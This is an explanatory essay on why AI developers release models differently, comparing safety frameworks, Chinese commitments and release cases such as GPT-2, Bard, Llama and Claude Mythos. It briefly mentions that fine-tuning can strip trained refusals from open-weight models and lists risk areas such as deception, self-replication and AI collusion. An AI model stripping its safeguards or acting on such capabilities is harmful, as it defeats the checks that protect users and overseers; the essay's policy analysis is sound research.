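# How national and organizational cultures shape when AI developers release their models

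## Release norms, culture and the other reasons developers differ

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models differ widely in who they allow to use each new model and in what form. One developer sells a model to the public and keeps a more sensitive version for approved customers, while another puts the whole model online for anyone to download. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) found no commonly adopted standard for publishing advanced models, so one company could freely publish a model that another considered too dangerous.

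National or company culture is one possible reason developers release their models at different times. But developers also differ in the laws they work under, how much computing power they have, how they earn money and how far behind the leading developers they are. To attribute a difference in release timing to culture, a researcher has to show that these other causes do not already account for it.

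### Forms of release

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, distinguished six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open. Most of what companies now do falls into four broader forms of release.

The most closed option is internal use only, where the company's own staff work with the model and nobody outside can access it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) argues that economic and strategic incentives may quickly increase the number of systems that companies use only in-house. Outsiders learn little about this use. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that legal duties apply mainly when a company releases a system externally. A developer that looks cautious because it hasn't released its strongest model may therefore be using that model internally every day.

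Under restricted access, the developer admits only vetted users or organizations. Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, limited Claude Mythos 5.1 to partners in areas such as cybersecurity and the life sciences in September 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Tests of an earlier version of Mythos illustrate the company's worry about such models. That version took 31 minutes to write working attack code for an already disclosed flaw in the core of Windows, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). OpenAI similarly restricted access to its own cyber-capable models.

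With paid access, any customer can use the model through a website, an app or an API (a connection through which other software sends requests). The model stays on computers that the developer controls, so the developer can screen requests and close accounts. Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic put on general sale alongside Mythos 5.1, cost $10 per million input tokens (fragments of text) and $50 per million output tokens.

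A developer gives up that control when it publishes a model's weights. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model, modify it and pass it on. Most such releases leave out the training data, so calling them "open source" usually overstates how open they are. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call this step one-directional, meaning that a company can publish a closed model's weights later but can never withdraw them once they are published. Users can also remove the model's trained refusals through fine-tuning, a short round of further training.

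A single model can pass through several of these forms. Z.ai, a Chinese developer that helped write the framework, gave its model GLM-5.3 first to vetted security partners, then to wider groups and API customers. It published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

### Norms, thresholds and kinds of culture

A release norm is an expectation, shared within a company or country, about what someone must show or do before a model is released and what form the release should take. A release threshold is a narrower concept, the level of capability or risk at which a developer withholds a model, restricts it or adds safeguards.

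*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes two main types of threshold. A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm directly. In American aviation, for example, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. A capability threshold uses something the model can do, such as giving real help to a person who wants to make a biological weapon, as a stand-in for risk. AI companies rely on capability thresholds because they can test a model's abilities far more reliably than they can estimate the chance of a catastrophe. Many set them out in a frontier safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that these frameworks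 vary in how they define risk tiers and in how large a buffer they leave below each threshold.

National culture means the values and habits of judgement common in a country. Researchers usually measure it with survey averages. The best-known set comes from Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist who analysed questionnaires from IBM employees in dozens of countries around 1970. The later version of his model has six dimensions: power distance (how far people accept unequal power), individualism, masculinity (how far people value competition and achievement over care and quality of life), long-term orientation, indulgence, and uncertainty avoidance.

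Uncertainty avoidance is the dimension most obviously relevant to release. It measures how uncomfortable people are with ambiguity, and so how much they want rules, routines and expert assurance. Hofstede warned against reading it as fear of risk. People in a high-scoring country may accept a familiar danger, such as fast driving, but object to a small danger that nobody can yet describe. *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?* (Clahsen, van Kamp and colleagues, 2018) lists Hofstede's model as only one of eight frameworks that might explain why governments treat the same hazard differently.

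Edgar Schein, an American organizational psychologist, defined organizational culture as a pattern of shared basic assumptions that a group developed while solving its problems and teaches to newcomers as the correct way to think (quoted in full in *Infection prevention control and organisational patient safety culture*). *Development of a New Index to Assessing the Safety Culture* describes Schein's three levels of culture. Artifacts are what a visitor can see and hear. Espoused values are the principles that members openly endorse. Basic assumptions are the deepest level, are often unconscious, and come partly from national culture as well as from the organization's own history.

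For an AI developer, the artifacts would include the pre-launch review meeting, and the espoused values would include the safety framework. A basic assumption might be that a model ships on the planned date unless somebody gives a reason to stop it. Staff would rarely write this assumption down, but it could matter more than the framework. A written policy is therefore weak evidence about culture until somebody compares it with what the company did.

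Safety culture is the part of organizational culture that concerns how much weight an organization gives safety against other goals. The term dates from 1988, after the Chernobyl nuclear disaster, according to *Patient safety culture in care homes for older people*. That paper also quotes a 1993 definition from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which describes safety culture as the product of the values, attitudes, competencies and patterns of behaviour that determine an organization's commitment to safety and its proficiency at it. Specialists complain about the number of rival definitions. *Business as usual”?* uses the old shorthand "the way we do things around here" instead.

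### A simple decision rule

Suppose that a release would bring a benefit B and carries a probability p of causing a harm H. A developer that compares expected values releases the model if B is greater than p × H. Dividing by H gives the threshold:

p* = B / H

The developer releases when its estimate of p is below p*.

If B is 10 and H is 1,000, in any common unit, Firm A's threshold is 10 / 1,000, or 1%. Firm B expects the same benefit but weighs harm twice as heavily, so H counts as 2,000 and its threshold is 0.5%. Both firms test a model, agree on every fact about it, and put the risk at 0.7%. Firm A releases the model because the expected harm of 7 is less than the benefit of 10, while Firm B counts the expected harm as 14 and does not release it.

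The form of release changes the calculation because it changes p. If the same model carries a risk of 0.3% behind an interface and 0.7% as open weights, Firm B can sell access without releasing the weights. Tse and colleagues similarly argue that an open-weight model should cross a danger threshold at a lower level of capability than a closed one, because more people can alter it and the developer can no longer monitor its use.

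Suppose both firms now count only marginal risk, the extra risk that a release adds to what is already available from others. If rivals' models already create a risk of 0.5%, the new model adds 0.2%. Firm A weighs an expected extra harm of 2 against the benefit of 10, Firm B weighs 4 against 10, and both release, although their values have not changed. They would now disagree only about a model that added between 0.5% and 1%.

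There is a good argument for counting this way, since a refusal that leaves the world no safer has drawbacks and protects nobody. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) explains that marginal risk is also easier to measure than total risk, because catastrophes are too rare to supply good data. But the answer depends on the baseline. A company can compare its model with unaided human performance, the technology of an earlier year, its own previous model or a competitor's. Measured against a world without modern AI, the model in the example carries the full 0.7%, and Firm B withholds it.

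Comparison with competitors has two further weaknesses. First, a developer that counts only the harm its release adds should also count only the benefit it adds. If rivals' products already supply 7 of the 10 units of benefit, only 3 remain, and Firm B, facing a weighted harm of 4, should hold back after all. Second, small additions accumulate. Three successive releases that each add 0.2 percentage points take the total from 0.5% to 1.1%, above even Firm A's limit, though each passed its test. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns of this pattern and finds developers inconsistent about which baseline they use. Some safety frameworks also contain a competitor clause, which ties a developer's safeguards to what its rivals do. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading its regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a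 competitor had caused more deaths.

The rule is a simplification, since nobody can yet estimate p for a frontier model to a tenth of a percentage point. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to decisions with this much uncertainty and with harms that are hard to measure. The rule is useful for showing where two developers can differ.

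### Where culture can enter

Developers may disagree about p. Clahsen and colleagues call it interpretative ambiguity when experts read the same evidence differently, as they have over whether the weedkiller glyphosate causes cancer. Two safety teams could watch a model give a novice sound advice on growing a pathogen and disagree about whether the novice would still fail at the laboratory work. Developers may also disagree about H. Experts who accept the same estimate can still disagree about whether the risk is acceptable, which is normative ambiguity.

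An outsider can seldom tell these reasons apart. Firm B would also have refused if it had weighed harm as Firm A does but put the risk at 1.4%. Companies could remove the doubt by stating how much risk they accept, but *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) found that no AI developer did so explicitly; each revealed its tolerance only through its choice of safeguards. For example, Z.ai judged its model GLM-5.3 fit to publish. Anthropic then argued in a report that the model's free availability posed a major risk of cyberattacks, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an article in *MIT Technology Review*. The two companies may have differed over the evidence or over the acceptable risk, and they also compete for customers.

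The burden of proof matters most when the estimate is vague. If the evidence puts p between 0.2% and 1.5% and the threshold is 1%, nobody can show which side of the threshold p is on. A company that releases unless somebody proves danger will therefore go ahead, while one that requires proof of safety will wait, even though B, H and the evidence are the same for both. If uncertainty avoidance affects release at all, it most likely does so through the burden of proof, because it concerns discomfort with the unknown more than the size of a loss.

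A single company can place the burden of proof differently for different models. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, did so in December 2026, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). Its conditions allow it to publish a model weaker than the strongest existing open-weight reference, but a model that matches or exceeds the reference needs further analysis, mitigation and approval. In the highest tier, DeepSeek may not publish weights without documented evidence of a sufficient safety margin. It makes the comparison separately for each area of risk, such as cyberattacks or loss of control, so a model that is ordinary overall can still fall into the strictest tier for one area.

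Release decisions also depend on who has the authority to block a release. At Meta, a leadership team reviews the remaining risk and then approves the release, asks for more testing or requires further safeguards, according to passages from the company's framework in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). Koessler and colleagues suggest that breaches of a risk threshold could instead go to the board or a regulator with veto power. The choice depends partly on organizational culture and partly on regulatory style, which is a country's established way of making decisions about risk, including whose expertise counts. In American aviation, for example, the regulator rather than the manufacturer sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents.

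### Rival explanations and how to separate them

Law can override everything in a developer's release rule, so a model's availability can change even when the developer's values don't. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign staff, from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* reports that the company disabled both models for every customer to comply. Willison (2026) quotes the company's statement that the government's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no specific details of the security concern.

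A shortage of chips can push a company towards openness, whatever its people believe. A developer that sells access must run the model for every customer, which takes a great deal of hardware, while one that publishes weights lets users supply their own. The business model also matters. A company that relies on subscriptions loses revenue by giving its best model away, while Nvidia, which sells the chips that models run on, gains from models that anybody can run. *Media Monitor* reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wants the United States to develop more open models, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, favours more caution. Each position suits the company's revenue, but may still be sincere.

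Distance from the frontier is the easiest of these causes to mistake for culture. Under a marginal-risk rule, which counts only the risk a release adds, a developer that trails the leaders can publish nearly everything because stronger models are already available. A leader with the same rule and the same values has to count the full risk of any new capability.

Three comparisons help separate these explanations from culture and from one another. The table shows what one would expect to see if each explanation were the main cause.

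| Main cause | Firms within one country | One firm over time | Firms in different countries with the same incentives |
|---|---|---|---|
| National culture | Similar practice | Slow change | Practice differs by country |
| Organizational culture | Practice differs | Change after leaders or staff turn over | Practice differs, but not by country |
| Law | Similar practice | Change when the rules change | Practice differs where the rules do |
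| Access to chips | Practice follows supply | Change when supply changes | Similar practice |
| Business model | Practice follows source of revenue | Change when the source of revenue changes | Similar practice |
| Distance from the frontier | Leaders differ from followers | Change as the firm gains or loses ground | Similar practice |

Release practices differ even within the United States. Anthropic keeps its models closed. Thinking Machines, also American, published the weights of two models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, in 2026, and committed in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) to choosing the most open option that the evidence supports. National culture and law cannot explain a difference between two companies that share both. Company culture might, but so might distance from the frontier. In October 2026 the eight highest-ranked models on one widely used leaderboard were all closed,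 so the two companies probably differed in how close they were to the frontier.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban* that Anthropic was the only major AI lab that had not signed a July 2026 letter on open weights. Other major labs also earn their money from closed models, so the business model alone is a poor explanation for Anthropic's decision. Signing a letter requires little of a lab, though, and belongs with Schein's espoused values.

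It is harder than it looks to tell why a firm changed course. The cause of the June shutdown is clear because it is a dated, signed document. But a developer that published its early models and withholds its later ones may have kept the same threshold while its models grew strong enough to cross it. The firm's norm has changed only if it treats two equally risky models differently. To count as a change of culture, the shift would also have to follow new leaders or new staff, with no new law or rival to explain it.

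DeepSeek, in China, and Thinking Machines, in the United States, are roughly comparable because both publish weights and trail the best closed models. Within about four months of each other, they committed to similar policies that allow more open releases when the evidence of safety is stronger. Shared incentives seem to explain this similarity better than national culture does. However, this is only one pair of companies, and the comparison relies on what they wrote before either had applied its policy to many difficult cases.

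## What developers' written safety policies commit them to

Written policies are the easiest evidence about release norms to compare, because many developers publish them. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of a frontier safety framework in 2023. Sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish one, and four more joined later. Twelve companies had done so by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

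The American companies wrote dissimilar safety policies, although they should have written similar ones if national culture shaped them. The comparison between countries is much less secure because so few companies outside the United States have published frameworks.

### How SaferAI scored twelve frameworks

SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, scored all twelve in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Its 65 criteria, each with a checklist, adapt practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the company states the most risk it will accept in each area, which it can express as a scenario or a number of deaths.

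A company scores 0% on a criterion it never mentions, 10% if it only acknowledges it, 25% if it partly addresses it, and 50%, 75%, 90% or 100% if it addresses it more fully. Commitments worded "we will" score higher than those worded "we may consider". One researcher scored how companies identify, analyse and treat risks, and another scored risk governance, meaning who decides, who can object and who checks. Two more researchers then reviewed every score. Anthropic scored 26%, 21%, 41% and 49% on the four groups of criteria, which count equally, for an overall score of 34%.

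That was the highest score. Cohere, a Canadian company, scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. SaferAI also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best provision that any of the twelve had adopted on each criterion.

A company that copied everyone's best work would score 75% on risk governance, while the median company scores 20%. Banks and airlines have long had risk officers, audits and board committees, so AI companies could adopt them now. On risk analysis, the same company would score only 39%, perhaps because nobody yet knows how to do it well. A low governance score is therefore better evidence about a company's choices than a low risk analysis score.

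All these scores rate only what the policies say. SaferAI acknowledges that a company with careful practices and a policy that lacks detail may score too low, while one that makes detailed promises and breaks them may score too high. xAI, for example, committed to sharing evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. The method also gives credit for having a threshold even if the company set it too high to catch a dangerous model in time. Scorers can also reasonably disagree about whether a company has addressed a criterion "partially", which scores 25%, or "moderately", which scores 50%.

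### Differences within and between countries

Of the four groups of criteria, risk governance is the most closely related to organizational culture. The table lists each company's risk governance score beside its overall score.

| Company | Owner's country | Risk governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 49% | 34% |
| G42 | United Arab Emirates | 38% | 24% |
| OpenAI | United States | 35% | 33% |
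| Microsoft | United States | 25% | 18% |
| NVIDIA | United States | 23% | 16% |
| Amazon | United States | 21% | 18% |
| Naver | South Korea | 18% | 10% |
| xAI | United States | 16% | 16% |
| Meta | United States | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | United States | 12% | 20% |
| Magic | United States | 10% | 11% |
| Cohere | Canada | 7% | 8% |

The nine US-owned companies average 23% on risk governance, with scores from 10% to 49%, and the three foreign companies average 21%. Individual provisions also don't divide by nationality. OpenAI and Naver share the top score for board oversight, 90%, because each gives its board power over the final decision. G42 is the only company with a formal risk committee of managers, and Anthropic is the only one that describes a dedicated executive risk officer in detail.

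Among companies behind the frontier, American and foreign developers seem to score about the same. SaferAI counts Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta as the companies with the most capable models. The four other American companies average 20%, almost the same as the three foreign ones.

However, three foreign companies are far too few to settle the matter. Each comes from a different country, so Naver's 18% could reflect South Korea or just Naver. SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's framework, so G42's score may partly reflect SaferAI's own idea of a good policy. Without G42, the foreign average falls from 21% to 12.5%. A company's nationality isn't always clear, either. Google DeepMind counts as American here because Google owns it, but its headquarters are in London.

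SaferAI could also score only the companies that had published something. It names six that had made the Seoul promise but not kept it: 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) in China, Mistral in France, the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates, and Inflection AI in the United States. Counting these with the twelve it scored, nine of the ten American companies had published a framework, compared with three of the eight others. This gap is much larger than the national difference in scores, but it may have little to do with culture, since American companies lead the frontier and face the most pressure to explain themselves.

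### Risk culture on paper and in practice

SaferAI scores risk culture separately, and eight of the twelve companies get 10% or less. NVIDIA scores highest, at 75%, and says it builds risk awareness into engineers' daily work, interviews engineering teams about early signs of trouble and holds regular safety drills. Anthropic and xAI each score 50%. Anthropic commits to compulsory training in information security, and xAI says it may survey employees about important future developments in AI.

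A company can score well here without a clear rule about which models to hold back. METR found no capability thresholds or conditions for halting deployment in NVIDIA's framework, for example. The eight low scores are also weak evidence of poor culture, since a company may have strong habits that it never thought to describe in a policy about catastrophic risk.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a partial check on these promises. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, asked seven experts to grade nine companies on 37 indicators. These cover written policies as well as the tests companies ran, harmful incidents and the treatment of whistleblowers. Anthropic scored highest, with 2.66 on a scale from 0 to 4.3. xAI, which had matched Anthropic on SaferAI's risk-culture criterion, received 0.65, a failing grade. The institute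 found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI and no procedure connecting a crossed threshold to a release decision. The index does not cover NVIDIA, which had the highest risk-culture score.

Whistleblowing shows a similar gap. SaferAI gave xAI 75% for its written protections for staff who report problems, but the institute's reviewers failed xAI on governance and accountability. They also judged that Meta's conduct did not match its whistleblowing policy, because it had enforced a non-disparagement agreement, which restricts criticism of the company. In Schein's terms, Meta's policy was an espoused value, and its enforcement of the agreement is better evidence of the company's underlying assumptions.

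The two assessments agree more closely on whole companies. Of the five companies in both, Anthropic ranks first, OpenAI second and xAI last each time, while Meta and Google DeepMind swap places. SaferAI puts Meta slightly ahead because Meta made more explicit commitments about modelling threats and monitoring released models. In the index, Google DeepMind is well ahead, scoring 2.01 to Meta's 1.32.

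This agreement means less than it seems to, because the index doesn't measure only practice. The Future of Life Institute relied mainly on public information and could not verify what companies told it. It also used SaferAI's indicators for one of the index's six domains, although its own reviewers did the grading. Both methods favor companies that disclose more, and the institute concedes that its approach may undervalue safety culture because culture is hard to observe.

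The institute concluded that inadequate safety is a global problem rather than a regional one. It gave failing grades to xAI (American), DeepSeek (Chinese) and Mistral (European). Still, the top four companies are all American-owned. Z.ai and Alibaba, both Chinese, come next with 0.88 and 0.87. Neither had a published framework, which lowered their scores regardless of what they did in private.

### Thresholds and what happens when a model crosses one

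METR looked for nine common elements in the twelve published frameworks. All twelve companies described safeguards for released models, some form of accountability and a way to update the policy. Eleven promised to protect their model weights from theft. Nine set capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting deployment, and eight for halting development.

METR checked whether each policy included an element, so a vague promise counted as much as a firm one. SaferAI graded how strong the promises were, and it gave no company more than 50% for its commitment to stop when its safeguards fall short. Eight companies scored 25% or less.

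Most frameworks cover biological weapons and cyberattacks, and many cover AI that automates AI research. They differ more on other risks. Google DeepMind includes manipulation and misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Cohere concentrates on harms such as malware, child sexual exploitation and illegal discrimination. It leaves out self-replicating AI because it considers research into the danger still immature, which places the burden of proof on those who think the danger is real.

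Companies' thresholds for the same risk differ in who gets help and what that help is compared with. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological weapons if it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Microsoft has a "High" level for helping someone with a science education and a "Critical" level for helping someone with little skill. Meta's July 2025 framework was more permissive because its highest threshold applied only if a model would "uniquely enable" an attack, so a Meta model could stay below the threshold if a rival's model was equally capable. Rivals' models don't change OpenAI's 2021 baseline, although OpenAI also has a competitor clause.

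Companies also define catastrophe differently. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. xAI's threshold for catastrophic misuse is more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Neither company says what probability of such harm it would accept, so xAI's lower threshold doesn't show that it is more cautious. SaferAI found that all twelve frameworks omit this probability.

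How much a threshold constrains a company also depends on what the company must do after a model crosses it. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model that reaches "High" until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. It also requires safeguards during development for a model that reaches "Critical". A Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence, but OpenAI's leaders can decide without it, and the board can reverse their decision. The Future of Life Institute could not establish which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives.

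METR's December 2025 list is now partly out of date. In February 2026, Anthropic removed its commitment to pause unilaterally. In April 2026, Google DeepMind updated its framework and Meta published a second one, which added loss of control to the risks it covers. According to the institute's reviewers, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause. These four are half of the eight companies that METR credited with conditions for halting development, so that count now overstates how firm the promises are.

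### Chinese frameworks and commitments

SaferAI scored no Chinese company because none had published a safety framework. The Future of Life Institute still found none from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba when it stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026. But Chinese research institutes, industry bodies and standards committees had written several documents about the risks these frameworks cover.

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organization, wrote the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in 2025. It is the closest to an American company's framework. It analyses a risk by looking at where people use the model, where the threat comes from and which capability makes the harm possible. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the laboratory then applied this method to seven areas: cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks,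 persuasion, uncontrolled AI research, deception, self-replication and collusion between AI systems. Only some American companies cover the last three.

The laboratory's researchers, Chen, Lu and colleagues, sorted risks into three zones. Models in the green zone are suitable for routine deployment, those in the yellow zone need stronger safeguards and controlled deployment, and those in the red zone require suspending development or deployment. These zones closely resemble the tiered thresholds of OpenAI and Meta. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes the laboratory's evaluations as building on global best practices, so specialists in different countries seem to be borrowing from one another. But the laboratory cannot make DeepSeek or Alibaba suspend work on a model that reaches the red zone.

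Chinese companies have signed a looser set of promises. Seventeen made voluntary safety commitments through the AI Industry Alliance of China, according to China Daily. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba signed the 2024 version, which a research institute under the industry ministry published. Signatories commit to defining realistic baselines for safety risk, testing regularly for security weaknesses and assessing how people might misuse AI in frontier fields. Each company chooses its own baseline, and the commitments don't specify a capability at which it must hold a model back. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers dismissed the commitments as generic.

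The alliance's members restated the commitments in 2025 with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks. AI Frontiers noted that DeepSeek did not join that round. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that thirteen companies also signed separate commitments on AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision.

The table compares these documents with three American frameworks and the conditions DeepSeek set in December 2026.

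| Document | Risk areas | Threshold | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2025) | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | "High" and "Critical" capability | Safeguards before deployment; at "Critical", during development too |
| Meta (July 2025) | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons | Model would uniquely enable a catastrophic attack | Development stops if Meta cannot reduce the risk |
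| Google DeepMind (2026) | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI research, misalignment | "Critical capability levels" | Mitigations; unclear who can halt deployment |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI (2025) | Seven areas, including deception and self-replication | Yellow and red zones | Controlled deployment, then suspension |
| Chinese industry commitments (2024, restated 2025) | General reliability and misuse in frontier fields | Each company sets a baseline | Nothing specified |
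| DeepSeek (December 2026) | Judged area by area, including cyberattacks and loss of control | Model matches or exceeds the strongest open-weight reference | Further analysis and approval; in the highest tier, proof of a safety margin before publishing weights |

Chinese companies may have been slower to publish their own safety policies because of how China regulates AI. Its main AI standards body issues a national AI Safety Governance Framework for the whole sector, and companies that follow official guidance may see little need to write their own. According to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), the framework's September 2025 version reflected growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models.

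Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), based on conversations around China's largest AI conference, similarly found that leading Chinese developers generally treat safety as a legal obligation rather than a research priority of their own. The authorities concentrate on information security and political content. Zhang Linghan, a Chinese law professor quoted in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), said that the country's frontier AI rules rely mainly on researchers' ethics and timely reports to the government. A Chinese company might therefore tell officials things that an American company would publish. Outsiders can't check how often this happens, and reporting to Chinese officials would not explain why Mistral, in France, also had no published framework.

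Chinese practice then changed quickly in the second half of 2026. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* covered Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3 in September, followed in October by a new safety department at ByteDance and limits on cyber offence in Moonshot's Kimi models. DeepSeek's conditions came in December. National culture rarely changes in six months, so it is a poor explanation for this shift. The shift more likely came from more capable models and new official guidance, including the third version of the standards body's framework, issued in September.

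DeepSeek's threshold is also closer to Meta's 2025 rule than to the Shanghai framework. Both companies compared a new model with what others had already made possible, and both were known for open weights. Shared incentives may again matter more than nationality.

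## How individual companies made their release decisions

Six decisions that American companies made between 2019 and 2026 show their release norms in practice. No law or government order dictated any of them, so the main possible explanations besides culture are commercial.

### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a short prompt into a passable news story. OpenAI was then a non-profit laboratory that had promised to share its research, but it published only a small version with 124 million parameters. It withheld the full model, which had 1.5 billion, because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November.

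OpenAI initially had little evidence that GPT-2 was dangerous. Its researchers could see that the text was fluent, but they didn't know whether anyone would misuse it, and they used the nine months to find out. In a survey by researchers at Cornell University, readers gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version that was already public. Two graduate students had also published their own copy of the full model by then, so releasing the original added very little risk. Kobie (2026), in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, recalls GPT-2 as a model that OpenAI didn't release because it was too dangerous, but OpenAI did release it, only later than usual.

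OpenAI's culture is a strong explanation for its delay in releasing the full GPT-2 model. Its charter had predicted ten months earlier that safety concerns would reduce how much it published. Critics called the delay a publicity stunt, and OpenAI did set up a profit-making arm in March 2019. But it had no GPT-2 product to protect, and a company guarding a trade secret would not have published the full model that November.

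OpenAI sold access to GPT-3, GPT-2's successor, but kept the weights private. It didn't publish another open-weight language model until August 2025, and it delayed that release as it had delayed GPT-2's. The Decoder (2025) quotes OpenAI's head of research, Aidan Clark, explaining the delay: "This one can't be deprecated." Most of the people who built GPT-2 had left by then. Either OpenAI had taught newcomers to be cautious, or almost any developer hesitates before an irreversible step.

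### Google's chatbots before ChatGPT

Google had capable chatbots well before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Its researchers described one, Meena, in January 2020 but withheld a public demonstration because of concerns about safety and bias. Google announced a successor, LaMDA, in 2021 and let outsiders try it only through a limited test app. Two engineers who helped build these systems left to found their own chatbot company.

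Google had sound evidence against release, since the models invented facts and repeated prejudices. It had also published AI principles and had staff who reviewed new products against them. But its executives also gave employees a commercial reason: people trust Google's search results, so a chatbot's errors would hurt it more than they would hurt a start-up. A chatbot that answered questions directly might also have reduced clicks on search advertisements.

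Google announced its chatbot, Bard, about ten weeks after ChatGPT appeared. Bloomberg reported in April 2023 that internal reviewers had judged Bard unready and that their manager had overruled them. The manager said that she had added to their list of risks and passed it to senior executives, and that they had approved a limited, experimental launch.

Values rarely change in ten weeks, and the models still made things up. But after ChatGPT's release, Google could lose search users by not releasing a competing product. That raised B in the earlier decision rule, where a company releases if the risk is below B / H. Google may therefore have cared about harm as much as before, but it had not faced a serious competitor when it held back earlier.

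### Meta's retreat from open weights

Meta's AI laboratory had published its research freely since 2013, and in 2023 the company began freely publishing the weights of its Llama language models too. In July 2024 it published the largest, with 405 billion parameters. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued at the time that openness was good for the world and that Meta could afford it because selling access to models was not its business.

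A year later Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it published. In April 2026 the company released Muse Spark, the first model from its reorganized AI division, without the weights.

Meta's decision to withhold the weights of a stronger model could reflect a change in its organizational culture, a new business plan, or a threshold it had set earlier. Meta brought in a new head of AI in June 2025, and Yann LeCun, the laboratory's founder and a leading advocate of openness, left later that year. The previous Llama models had also disappointed users, spending on chips and salaries had risen steeply, and rivals could build on anything Meta gave away. However, Zuckerberg had said in April 2024, before the leadership changed, that Meta would stop publishing weights if a model's abilities made it irresponsible to continue.

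If Meta keeps even its weaker models closed when releasing them would add no marginal risk, its motive for closing models is probably commercial.

### xAI's release of Grok 4

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without a model card, although it had committed to sharing its evaluation results. An adviser to xAI said that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. It published a card on 20 August, six weeks after the launch. xAI may therefore have gathered the evidence on time and broken only the norm of showing it to others.

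Other companies had also departed from the norm of publishing a model card at release. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, its name for a model card, saying the model was not at the frontier. Google published the card for Gemini 2.5 Pro some weeks after the model became available. xAI could not argue that Grok 4 was not at the frontier, because it was advertising the model as the most intelligent in the world.

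xAI's omission of a model card is better explained by speed than by saving money, since the company was founded only in 2023 and was trying to catch up, and a card costs almost nothing compared with training a model. Law doesn't explain the difference, because no American law required a card from any of these companies. Of the six cases, this one gives the clearest sign of a difference between companies' cultures. Consistent with this, the Future of Life Institute later failed to find a meaningful safety team at xAI. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticized the omission, which suggests that safety staff across the industry shared an expectation that xAI's managers did not.

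### Anthropic's restriction of Claude Mythos

Anthropic declined to release Claude Mythos to the public in April 2026 and gave access only to approved organizations. It based this decision mainly on the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Restricted access gave the companies that maintain important software time to fix it before attackers had a similar tool.

Restricting the release suited Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI partly over safety. It also made commercial sense, because the company was short of computing power and sold mainly to large organizations, and a small group of big customers is cheaper to serve than the public. By June, Anthropic had put a model of similar ability, with more safeguards, on general sale, so the restriction only postponed most of the revenue.

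Government pressure is a weaker explanation for why Anthropic restricted Mythos. The company did so two months before the Trump administration asked OpenAI, in June 2026, to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes that request as the first of its kind to an American company before a launch.

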